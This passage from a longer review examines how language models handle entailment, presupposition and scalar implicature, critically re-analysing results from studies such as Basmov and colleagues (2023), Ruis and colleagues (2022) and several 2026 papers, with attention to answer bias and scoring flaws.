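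The imaginary reasoner's floor would be 0.60, the average of 1.00 and 0.20, although Hasan and colleagues say a competent reasoner should have a floor near 1. A reasoner with flawless logic would therefore rank below Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 12B.

Their paper answers part of this objection. They acknowledge that questions with "not" can invite agreement, and they leave "not correct" and "not valid" out of the floor but keep "Does it not follow ...?". They also recalculate the floor from plain questions alone and find that it still exceeds 0.5 in only ten models and has a correlation of 0.90 with the full floor. This supports their claim that many models, most of them small, favour one answer whatever the question.

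It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that state-of-the-art models fail at this kind of reasoning. On plain questions, Opus 4.7's floor rises from 0.570 to 0.870 and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.675 to 0.977. The paper never defends treating Yes as the correct answer to "Is it false that ...?". It calls the three invalid patterns uncontroversial, which justifies rejecting the conclusion but not calling it false.

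### Errors on plain questions

Sonnet 4.6 is an exception because its floor hardly changes without the negated questions. It accepted 35% of the plain invalid items. Part of this comes from items that infer that two things are probable together because each is probable on its own. This is invalid because two independent events with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of both happening. Sonnet rejected the inference 96.5% of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 56.5% of the time when it concerned one person who will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation.

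That second version is a poor test because its conclusion does follow if the presentation is at the event. Savir can't give the presentation without attending, so the chance of both equals the chance of the presentation. This explains only some of Sonnet's errors, however. To average 0.648 overall, Sonnet must also have accepted more than 40% of the items in the other two invalid patterns, which go from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certain".

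Some items classed as valid are doubtful too. The step from "must" to "probably" pairs the premise "Savir must be at the party" with a question about what *will* happen. "Must" can express either an obligation or a conclusion from evidence. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examines this ambiguity in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Obligation is the more natural reading when the party is in the future, and people don't always do what they are obliged to do. Hasan and colleagues nevertheless include this step among the inferences they consider beyond dispute.

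GPT-5.4 mini often failed on one of the simplest patterns. If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, then it is probable that Savir will be, and also probable that Ashwin will be. On plain questions, the model accepted this inference only 23% of the time for the person named first and 66% of the time for the person named second. Opus 4.7 was also inconsistent, but less so, at 82% and 95%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B accepted both inferences every time.

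## Trivial entailments, and what embedding a sentence does to them

If Sam violated the school's jewelry policy, then Sam violated something. This inference involves no negation and no judgement about likelihood. In 2023, Basmov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on similarly simple inferences. They then embedded the same sentences after phrases such as "She realized that", which preserve the inference, or "I suspect that", which cancel it.

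### Four kinds of item

| Item type | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" or "something" | Sam violated the school's jewelry policy. | Sam violated something. | entailment | 100% |
| Monotonicity, valid | She planted blue and purple pansies in the flower bed. | She planted pansies in the flower bed. | entailment | 89% |
| Monotonicity, invalid | Susan made a dress for Jill. | Susan made a long dress for Jill. | neutral | 94% |
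| Uncertainty adverb | These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home. | These persons were inhabiting the home. | neutral | 100% |

Linguists call the first type grammatically specified entailments, because replacing a noun phrase with "someone" or "something" gives a valid conclusion whatever the words mean. For the adverb items, the team added each of nine adverbs, including "allegedly" and "probably", to the same 100 sentences.

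The monotonicity items come from MED, a 2019 dataset by Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues. The valid group includes inferences in both directions. The pansies example is upward, while the step from "All philosophers are mortal" to "All hegelians are mortal" is downward. Basmov and colleagues report one score for the whole group, so their results don't show whether downward inferences were harder for the models, as the MoNLI results might suggest.

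A few MED labels are doubtful. According to the answer key, "I don't eat chicken skin" entails "I don't eat chicken skin at any cost". ChatGPT called this neutral because the second sentence is more emphatic, and Basmov and colleagues concede that its reasoning made sense. People did worst on the valid monotonicity items, scoring 89%, so a model's score there should be compared with that figure rather than 100%.

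### Scores on the plain sentences

The prompt asked whether the second text is true, false or neutral given the first, and required a one-word reply.

| Model | "Someone" | Monotonicity, valid | Monotonicity, invalid | Uncertainty adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 39% | 25% | 28% | 4.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 53% | 43% | 42% | 9.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 9% | 21% | 37% | 19% |
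| LLaMA 2 70B (chat version) | 31% | 36% | 35% | 9% |
| gpt-4-0314 | 84% | 39% | 88% | 70% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 100% | 70% | 56% | 38% |

The most striking scores are for the adverb items, where text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 answered "true" nearly 80% of the time, as if words like "allegedly" were not there. "True" is arguably defensible as a loose answer after "probably", but hardly after "allegedly", and the published averages combine all nine adverbs, so they don't separate these cases. The prompt format alone does not explain such low scores, because the same prompt gave 71% accuracy on 300 pairs from SNLI.

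The comparison somewhat favors the human annotators. They saw examples of all three labels, though with other kinds of inference, while the models got only a short explanation of "neutral". The team also chose five annotators who had done reliable work for it before, and counted only their majority answer. These advantages probably explain some of the gap between 100% and 5%, but not most of it.

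### "She realized that" and "I suspect that"

A presupposition is information that a sentence takes for granted. "Jane returned to New York" takes for granted that Jane had been there before. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" takes for granted that a balloon did hit one, so it still entails "Something hit a light post". Words and constructions that do this, called presupposition triggers, include factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", and clauses such as "after he came" in "After he came, I cooked dinner".

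Non-factive verbs such as "suspect", "hope" and "believe" leave open whether the clause they embed is true. "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not entail that anything hit a light post, because the suspicion may be wrong, so the correct label is neutral.

Basmov and colleagues combined the sentences with 23 triggers and 23 non-factive expressions. They did not combine the adverb items with non-factives, because "I guess he allegedly worked all night" expresses uncertainty twice. Each of the seven resulting groups had 2,300 items, but gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and both GPT-4 snapshots answered only 100 from each.

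Text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 answered "entailment" more often after both triggers and non-factives, whatever the correct label. The table gives the share of "entailment" answers on the "someone" items. The last column averages accuracy after the two kinds of phrase, so always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

| Model | Plain | After a trigger | After a non-factive | Average accuracy on the embedded items |
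|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| text-davinci-003 | 39% | 65% | 51% | 53.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 53% | 72% | 57% | 56.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 9% | 6% | 4% | 27.5% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | 32% | 30% | 48.4% |
| gpt-4-0314 | 84% | 90% | 55% | 67.5% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 51.5% |

Gpt-4-0613 got every plain item right, but it also concluded that someone *has* given birth from sentences like "I hope Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth", an inference people never made. This makes its perfect score much less impressive, because a program that answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained a more specific version of the hypothesis would produce nearly the same results. Gpt-4-0314 got 16 plain items wrong, but its answers depended on the verb, which is better evidence that it understands the inference.

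The later snapshot did respond to non-factive verbs on the valid monotonicity items, where it answered "entailment" 71% of the time after triggers and 44% after non-factives. The earlier snapshot did so 39% and 16% of the time. It is unclear why the verbs made so little difference on the "someone" items. With 100 items spread over 23 verbs, each verb appears only about four times, too few to show whether some verbs led to more errors than others.

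Basmov and colleagues considered whether the models answer "true" when the premise and hypothesis share many words. They point out that the plain premises overlap more with the hypotheses than the embedded premises do, yet embedding made "entailment" answers more common. This is a good argument that overlap did not cause the increase, but overlap may still be one reason the models answered "true" so often to begin with.

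### One correct label per group

Grouping items by correct label helps expose an answer bias, but within one group the bias can look like skill. LLaMA 2 answered "neutral" to 61% of the plain "someone" items, where this was wrong, and to 65% after non-factives, where it was right. So its accuracy rose from 31% to 65%, although its answers had hardly changed. Basmov and colleagues noticed this and did not give the model credit for the increase.

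The overall scores have a similar weakness. "Neutral" is correct in seven of the eleven groups, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 64%. Gpt-4-0613 scored 59% and gpt-4-0314 scored 71%.

"False" is never the correct answer, which penalises models that use it loosely to mean "that doesn't follow". Gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 gave this answer to 51% of the invalid monotonicity items, such as the one about the long dress. A fairer comparison treats "false" and "neutral" as the same answer and gives equal weight to the four groups where the conclusion follows and the seven where it doesn't:

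| Model | "Entailment" where correct | "Entailment" where wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 42% | 48% | 47% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 56% | 61% | 48% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, with chain of thought | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13% | 18% | 48% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 34% | 46% | 44% |
| gpt-4-0314 | 63% | 22% | 70% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 85% | 52% | 67% |

A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this measure. The models before GPT-4 scored slightly lower, mainly because of the adverbs. Their scores on the individual groups varied widely, mostly because some models answered "true" more readily than others. Both GPT-4 snapshots scored clearly higher, and a change in answer bias cannot explain the improvement. The two snapshots also differ less on this measure than on the "someone" items, where they scored 84% and 100%.

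### Written reasoning moved the errors

Basmov and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model's accuracy on plain "someone" items fell from 53% to 7%, while its accuracy after non-factives rose from 40% to 99%. Both changes occurred because the model now answered "neutral" to at least 90% of the "someone" items, whether plain, after a trigger or after a non-factive.

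Its average over the eleven groups rose from 37% to 48%, which looks like progress. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 48% to 46%.

ChatGPT's reasoning suggests that this happened because it treated a vaguer statement as an unsupported one. In one example, the premise was that a deputy headmaster told a pupil to remove a crucifix, and the hypothesis was that he told her to do something. ChatGPT objected that the second text doesn't specify what he told her to do. The same mistake also produced correct answers by accident. "It was reported that every alien used some quarters" does not entail that every alien used coins, because the report may be false. ChatGPT answered "neutral", but its reason was that the second sentence doesn't name the type of coin.

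The team examined 55 such explanations by hand. In 51%, both the explanation and the answer were wrong, and in 24% a wrong explanation led to a correct answer. About 81% reflected a correct understanding of the task, so most errors did not come from misreading the instructions.

### Whether models learn entailment "naturally"

Basmov and colleagues conclude that language models do not learn the semantics of entailment "naturally", meaning as an automatic result of training on text. Their results support the narrower claim that models before GPT-4 could not reliably apply these inferences in response to a one-word prompt.

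The study tested only instruction-tuned models and acknowledges that the weakness could come from the base model or from the later tuning. Testing the base models would have been more relevant to what they learn from text alone. The scores also depended on the prompt. One paraphrase raised gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's accuracy on valid monotonicity items from 43% to 68% but lowered it on invalid ones from 42% to 8%.

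Language models also appear to encode monotonicity without being asked about it. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) examines words such as "any" and "ever", which normally occur in downward monotone positions, so "Mary didn't write any papers" is grammatical but "Mary wrote any papers" is not. It reports that the models used a general notion of monotonicity to predict where such words can appear. A model can therefore learn the distinction from text and still fail to use it when judging whether a conclusion follows.

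The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is evidence that models can acquire these inferences. But GPT-4's tuning, like InstructGPT's, may have included similar items, so it may not have acquired them "naturally". The later of the two GPT-4 snapshots also answered "entailment" far more readily, which is another reason to suspect tuning.

Nobody seems to have rerun the MED sample or the adverb items on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is the 2026 benchmark on probability words, where Gemma 4 31B rejected nearly all the plain invalid items. Those items include inferences from "probably" to "certain", so the best recent models apparently no longer ignore "probably".

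### Belief and hearsay in newer models

Several studies from 2026 test whether a model takes account of verbs like "believe" and "say". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) uses questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. The paper tests ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 expressions in place of "believe".

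With "believe", the models were on average 28 points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. Nguyen and Salim argue that the models assess whether the claim is true instead of answering the question. The reversal fits this explanation well, because a model that classifies a claim as false will readily answer that the user doubts it.

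Other evidence supports this. On false claims, accuracy was 25% when the model's written reasoning mainly checked the facts and 76% when it did not. Telling the model not to check the facts raised average accuracy for "believe" and three similar expressions from 48% to 81%, and telling it to check them lowered it to 37%.

As in Basmov and colleagues' test, "yes" is always correct, so some of the gain from the instruction could come from a greater tendency to say "yes". Nguyen and Salim varied the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". The question is also odd, and a listener might reasonably take it as a request to check the claim. Still, the errors resemble gpt-4-0613's answers after "I hope", because in both cases the embedded claim affected the answers more than the verb around it did.

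Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the effect of reported speech on probabilities instead of labels. Suppose the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang gave models either a strengthening or a weakening sentence of this kind and introduced it as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The measure was

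movement = (probability after strengthening − probability after weakening) / 2

If a model puts rain at 80% after one sentence and 40% after the other, the movement is 20 points. Across 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the movement was between 16 and 29 points. Adding "Someone said that" reduced it by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them. The models therefore generally treated hearsay as weaker evidence than fact, which the GPT-3.5 models had not done consistently with labels. The dataset has no human probabilities for comparison, so we don't know whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount.

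People, too, sometimes treat clauses embedded under such verbs as true. In a 2019 study by Alexis Ross and Ellie Pavlick, which Jhang cites, both people and BERT tended to do so. The annotators in the 2023 study almost never did, perhaps because their instructions explained what "neutral" means.

The verb "thinks" can suggest that a belief is mistaken. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which a character has a belief about where something is. With "thinks", both the models and people leaned towards the answer in which the character is wrong. The effect was stronger in larger models, so they had evidently learned this use of the verb. Strict entailment doesn't capture this suggestion, because the correct label is "neutral" whether or not the listener suspects a mistake.

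### Presuppositions in newer models

The triggers in the 2023 benchmark appeared in simple affirmative sentences. A presupposition normally still holds when the sentence is negated or qualified with a word like "might". "Taro might have come too" leaves open whether Taro came but presupposes that somebody else did.

*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) included sentences of this kind in a Japanese test of words like "also", "only" and "even". GPT-5.2 scored 85.1% on all 5,737 items but 41.5% on the 1,057 that required reasoning about presuppositions, which implies about 95% on the rest. The weakness extended to *mo* ("also"), whose presupposition linguists regard as well established. One smaller model's written reasoning sometimes treated "might" as cancelling the presupposition.

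Llama 3.1 8B had an overall accuracy of only 52.2%, but it scored 53.6% on the presupposition items, more than GPT-5.2. It answered "yes" to most of the questions, which probably raised its score on these items. The answer key has better support than most because three native speakers without linguistic training checked samples of the items, and the researchers discarded or re-examined those where the majority disagreed with the key.

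Sentences with "if" are harder to score because linguists' theories and ordinary judgements differ. From "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", most people conclude that Theo has a wife. Several formal theories predict only that he has a wife if he hates sonnets. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) tests four models, the largest with roughly a billion parameters, on about 8,500 pairs of such sentences and possible conclusions. The models' answers mostly matched people's, but an analysis of which words influenced those answers suggests that the models relied on surface patterns. Agreement with people is also weak evidence here, because the human label is "entailment" for most of the pairs and the models had first been trained on similar ones.

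In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used ratings instead of labels, asking 120 people and four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate how likely the presupposed fact is from 0 to 7. The 90 sentences varied in how closely their two halves were connected. For example, being a scuba diver makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, whereas flying to London has no bearing on whether somebody has a sister. The models whose ratings came closest to people's often gave less coherent reasons than the others. Another language model graded those reasons. In a sample, it agreed with two linguistics students on 79% of the judgements, while the students agreed with each other on 89%.

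A presupposition can also be false, and a good answer should then challenge it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured how factual accuracy changed as questions presupposed a claim more strongly. From the weakest to the strongest of five levels, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B with medium reasoning fell from 70.6% to 54.5%. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 61.6% without reasoning, but only from 68.2% to 67.3% with reasoning.

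## Implicatures: what speakers suggest without saying

Unlike a presupposition, which comes with a particular word or construction, an implicature arises when a listener compares what somebody said with what they could have said instead. People vary in how readily they make this comparison, so a model's answer can differ from the answer key without being wrong.

### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose a teacher says, "Some students passed the exam." A listener can reach "not all of them passed" in four steps, following an account that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice:

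1. Literally, the sentence means that at least one student passed, and possibly all of them did.
2. The teacher could have said "All students passed", which is just as simple and more informative.
3. A cooperative speaker who knew that all of them had passed would have said so.
4. The teacher knows the results, so not all of them passed.

Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature because it depends on a scale of words from weak to strong. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (Cho and Kim, 2024) uses this example to contrast an implicature with an entailment. Adding "In fact, all of them did" cancels the implicature, while adding "In fact, none of them did" produces a contradiction. The inference also fails when one of the steps fails. For example, if the teacher has marked only half the papers, "some" suggests nothing about the rest.

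In experiments, more people judge sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" false than true. The sentence is literally true but suggests that not all elephants are mammals, so neither answer is a mistake. The fairest standard for a model is therefore how often people draw that inference from the same sentence, but most tests still give each item one correct answer.

### GPT-3 and the office desks

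*Psycholinguistic Diagnosis of Language Models’ Commonsense Reasoning* (Cong, 2022) is an early test of GPT-3. It used 168 sentences from a study of people's brain responses, including "Some office buildings have desks and can become dusty". This sounds odd because it suggests that other office buildings have no desks. The sentence no longer sounds odd if "desks" is replaced with "plants". Another 82 items tested presuppositions. For example, "The guard spoke to him there" fits after "Seth went to jail" but not after "Seth went to a restaurant".

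GPT-3 passed if it gave the natural sentences a higher average log probability per token than the odd ones. It performed roughly at chance on both sets, though slightly better on implicatures. Cong presents the scores only in a chart. The model is listed as "GPT-3/InstructGPT", so it is unclear whether it was a base model.

The probability of a sentence depends on much more than its implicature. Offices and desks often appear together in text, which should make the odd sentence about desks more probable and could offset any effect of "some". Cong checked how often the nouns occur together and found that co-occurrence favoured the "good" sentence in 70% of the implicature items and 50% of the presupposition items. But in describing this check, Cong treats the desk sentence as the good one, while the paper's list of examples marks it as implausible.

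People may also perform at chance on some items. Two of the four versions of each sentence use a relative clause, as in "desks that are covered with dust", and people in the original study did not notice the problem in those versions. Even without the clause, only people with strong social communication skills showed a clear brain response to the problem. Cong did not collect human judgements in the format used for GPT-3.

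### Replies that mean yes or no

Indirect replies are easier to score. Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work", which means no. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges, each in six wordings. A model was right if it gave the correct answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the wrong one. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were unavailable, the researchers scored the written answer. People answered 86.2% correctly on average.

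| Model | Type | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | base | 57.7% | 68.7% | not reported |
| text-davinci-001 | instruction-tuned | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction-tuned | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 | instruction-tuned | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Cohere 52B | base | 58.5% | 65.1% | not reported |
| Cohere-command 52B | instruction-tuned | 60.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

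This study includes the real base GPT-3, whereas the study of negation used text-davinci-001 as its base model. Text-davinci-001 led base GPT-3 by 14.6 points without examples, but by only 5.8 once the base model had seen from five examples what an answer looked like. Between the two Cohere models, the gap instead grew from 1.7 points to 10.3, because the tuned model improved greatly with examples.

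Ruis and colleagues then randomly assigned the "yes" and "no" labels in the examples, and the accuracy of text-davinci-001 and Cohere-command did not fall. A model cannot learn what "I have to work" implies from random labels, so the examples must mainly have shown these models the format of the answer.

The type of tuning also mattered. Flan-T5, whose developers wrote instructions for whole datasets, scored 60.8% without examples in the prompt, little better than the base models. Ruis and colleagues think the best models did well because they had learned from a different instruction for each training example, though OpenAI has not published its training data. Cohere-command offers clearer evidence because Cohere built it directly from the base model in the table. In *PUB* (2024), a later benchmark, tuning also helped, but mostly in smaller models, while larger base and tuned models performed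 about equally well.

GPT-4 matched the human average only when it wrote out its reasoning. In one exchange, a speaker asks whether there is a bus to the station, and another replies, "You can't rely on it". The reply implies that there is a bus, but without writing out its reasoning, GPT-4 answered "no" for all six wordings of the prompt. When it did so, it answered correctly for five.

The researchers also separated 47 replies that mean much the same in any conversation from 94 whose meaning depends on the situation. The first group includes answering "You know all these people?" with "Some", and the second includes answering the offer of a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early". Most models did worse on the second group, as people did. GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from the first group, where a model could succeed by learning a fixed link between a word and an answer.

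### Stories with more than two answers

When a question has only two options, it is hard to tell why a model chose the wrong one. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses four or five options for most items. In one story, Nate is leaving the house when his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. One option is that she wants him to take the bag out (the intended meaning), and another is that she wants to know his plans (the literal one). Two others are related only to words or ideas in the story, such as that she wants Nate to bring his friends over.

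The materials included 20 to 40 items for each of seven phenomena: indirect requests, irony, metaphor, white lies, jokes, evasive replies and whether two sentences form a coherent story. The researchers compared seven models with 374 people. Text-davinci-002 scored above chance on all seven phenomena. When it missed the intended meaning, it usually chose the literal one, as people did, but it chose the literal meaning more often than they did. The models were weakest on jokes, irony and evasive replies. Text-davinci-002 picked the punchline that people preferred only 55% of the time.

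Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony and much less for metaphors and indirect requests, both in the best models and in 30 new participants. This makes sense, since "It is so pleasant here" is ironic only if the listener knows that the children are fighting, while "I am getting cold" works as a request almost anywhere.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the sentences or words of the stories, and the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphors. These models may have relied more on which words appeared than on what happened. But people might also infer a lot from "garbage", "wife" and "leave" in a random order, and nobody tested them on the shuffled stories.

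### Some words suggest more than others

People infer "not all" from "some" far more often than they infer "not brilliant" from "intelligent". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. A model that always draws such inferences is therefore as unlike people as one that never does. So *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) recommends testing whether a model reproduces the differences between words.

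In their study of scalar adjectives, Lin and colleagues used 152 items from three earlier experiments. About 40 people had answered each item, for example whether Mary, who called a problem hard, thinks it is not unsolvable. On only 37 items did at least half of the people say "yes". Gpt-4-0613 said "no" to at least 90% of the items, so it said "yes" to at most 15.

Lin and colleagues scored the models with macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" items. A model that always answered "no" would be right 76% of the time but score only about 0.43. GPT-4 averaged 0.695, compared with 0.816 for Flan-T5-xxl and 0.709 for a simple statistical model based on surprisal. The comparison favours Flan-T5, because the researchers tried three ways of converting its probabilities into answers and reported the best, while for GPT-4 they had only the answers.

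When GPT-4 could answer freely, it wrote that "likely" does not explicitly rule out certainty. This is correct under strict entailment, but most people answered differently. The yes-or-no key also discards much of the diversity it is meant to test, since it treats an item the same whether 19 of 40 people said yes or none did.

In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested smaller models on more material, using 60 word pairs in 100 sentences each. The six models came from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. "Accuracy" here means how often a model preferred the implicature, such as "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good". People don't always prefer the implicature, so a model that matched them would score well below 100%.

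In one format, the model had to choose between "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". Several Qwen2 conditions scored close to 100%, with no variation between word pairs. Cho warns that such a score does not necessarily indicate better reasoning. The implicature is option 1 in all the published prompts, so a model could get a perfect score by always choosing "1", regardless of the sentences. When the prompt presented one conclusion at a time, the Qwen2 models' results did vary between word pairs.

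Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences directly gave Qwen2 very low scores. The sentence with "not" has an extra word, which normally lowers its probability, and the paper describes no correction for length. This may explain much of the gap between the two methods.

It is also unclear whether the variation across word pairs resembled people's. Cho ordered the pairs and measured how steeply accuracy fell from first to last. With 60 pairs, the steepest possible slope is about −2.5 percentage points per pair, which occurs if a model always draws the inference for the first half and never for the second. Flan-T5 Large's slope was −2.37. If the pairs were ordered by human rates, this would be a remarkably close match with people, so the order probably came from each model's own answers. The paper reports no correlation with human rates.

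A model can also follow the human pattern but exaggerate it. "Even Tom solved it" suggests that Tom is not very able, while "Only Tom solved it" suggests that he is. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's average ratings of ability were 2.07 after "even" and 4.31 after "only". A language model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, a gap about 60% wider.

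### A question that changes the inference

How much a word suggests also depends on the conversation. "Some students passed" strongly suggests that not all did when it answers "Did all students pass?", but it may simply mean yes when it answers "Did any students pass?"

Cho and Kim tested this on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using 198 sentences from a collection of British texts. They first compared each sentence with two paraphrases, one beginning "Not all" and the other "Possibly all". The "Not all" version was closer to the original in 170 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. They take this as a preference for the implicature, but the odd wording of paraphrases like "Possibly all information should be secret" may have reduced their similarity to the original.

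Next, Cho and Kim put a question with "all" or "any" before each sentence. BERT showed no effect. For GPT-2, the median surprisal was 6.33 bits after "all" and 6.09 after "any". They compare this difference with the extra effort people need to work out the implicature after an "all" question.

The difference is small, equivalent to a probability about 15% lower. A question with "any" may also lead naturally to an answer with "some". The researchers estimated surprisal from the token GPT-2 would produce after the whole exchange, which is an indirect measure of how well the answer fits. The result suggests that the question affected GPT-2's predictions, but not that GPT-2 interpreted "some" differently.

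### Taking a suggestion back

Cancelling an implicature tests whether a model can give up an inference after drawing it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) presents 271 implicatures, each with a remark that cancels or weakens it. In one, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all do, and then adds, "I think they all do that now."

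The set includes 46 "some" items, 31 excerpts from newspaper articles, 144 short written dialogues and 50 exchanges from real phone calls. The models classified each suggested interpretation as true or false, first without the cancelling remark and then with it. A model counted as recognising the implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the probability of "true" fell when the remark was added. For comparison, 90 people rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale.

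The published scores also show how often a model lowered its estimate after accepting the implicature, labelled "withdrew" here:

| Model | "Some": accepted | withdrew | Dialogues: accepted | withdrew | Phone calls: accepted | withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 93% | 76% | 93% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83% | 97% | 81% | 95% | 44% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 93% | 98% | 77% | 99% | 42% | 95% |
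| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 75% | 77% | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 92% |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models struggle to update their beliefs, especially in natural conversation, but the table suggests that models had more trouble accepting the implicatures in the first place. GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted only 44% of the phone-call implicatures but withdrew about three quarters of those. Even an explicit denial lowered its probability estimate in just 50% of the phone calls, but it had already rejected most of the implicatures, and it could not lower an estimate that was already zero.

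The measurements for the closed models were also less precise, because the researchers estimated probabilities from ten answers per item and could have missed a small drop. They could read the open models' probabilities directly and detect any change.

The human scores, however, are generous. A model had to give "true" a higher probability than "false", but a participant's rating only had to exceed their own average across items, many of which included a cancelling remark. Participants also practised on six examples and had to try again if they gave an uncancelled implicature a low rating. Some of the gap on phone calls may therefore come from the scoring.

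"True" is the correct answer to every item without a cancelling remark, so answer bias affects these scores too. Qwen 3 0.6B accepted no implicatures of any kind, apparently because it favoured "false" throughout. Items with plausible but unsupported interpretations would have shown whether the higher scores reflect understanding or a tendency to answer "true".

### Longer reasoning and more literal answers

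In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning affects implicatures in 40 open and seven closed models, varying only how long each model could reason. A typical item tests whether the model concludes from "Some boys play" that the speaker believes not all boys play. Reasoning lowered acceptance of "some" implicatures from 89% to 83% in GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 67% in GPT-5.2, but both models improved on the written dialogues.

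In 30 of the 40 open models, reasoning significantly reduced such inferences from "some" (to "not all"), from "or" (to "not both"), or from both. In four models, reasoning increased them. The table gives the change in percentage points. The last column uses the yes-or-no replies on which Ruis and colleagues had tested their models. The three-way format omits the words "yes" and "no".

| Model | "Some" | "Some", three-way | "Or" | "Or", three-way | Indirect replies |
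|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 | −36.4 | −13.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −38.0 | −46.5 | −19.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −31.4 | −57.6 | −33.3 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 | −18.8 | −11.2 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 | +10.6 | −15.6 | +2.5 |

Among the gains on indirect replies, only R1-Distill-Llama-8B's is statistically significant. Other tests of context give stronger support. On another set of indirect answers, for example, Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result changed direction with the question format, so it is weak evidence of how the model generally interprets "some". DeepSeek-V4 drew more implicatures from "some" when it reasoned, by 9 to 17 points depending on the version.

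Kou and colleagues interrupted the models' written reasoning and asked for an immediate answer to find out when the answers changed. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and 1% at the end. In 67% of its reasoning traces for "some", it gave the "not all" answer at least once along the way but a literal answer at the end. Chance fluctuations probably raise that figure, because one "not all" answer at any of up to eight points was enough for a trace to count. Qwen3-32B's rate of "not all" answers also fell later in the reasoning, but it did not rise first.

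Given more time, people tend to change in the opposite direction. They take longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and they reject it less often under time pressure, though researchers dispute what this means. The models may use the extra time to check for strict entailment, which the word "conclude" in the question could encourage. The reasoning models that rejected "It might be raining" after "It might be raining or snowing" also followed textbook logic.

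The study had no human participants, so it measures the direction of the change but not the distance from human behaviour. Still, 1% is very low for an inference that people drew from every "some" item in the cancellation study. Kou and colleagues point out that a reasoning assistant may therefore read "some of the tests failed" as allowing that all of them did.

### Reasoning about speakers or learned answers

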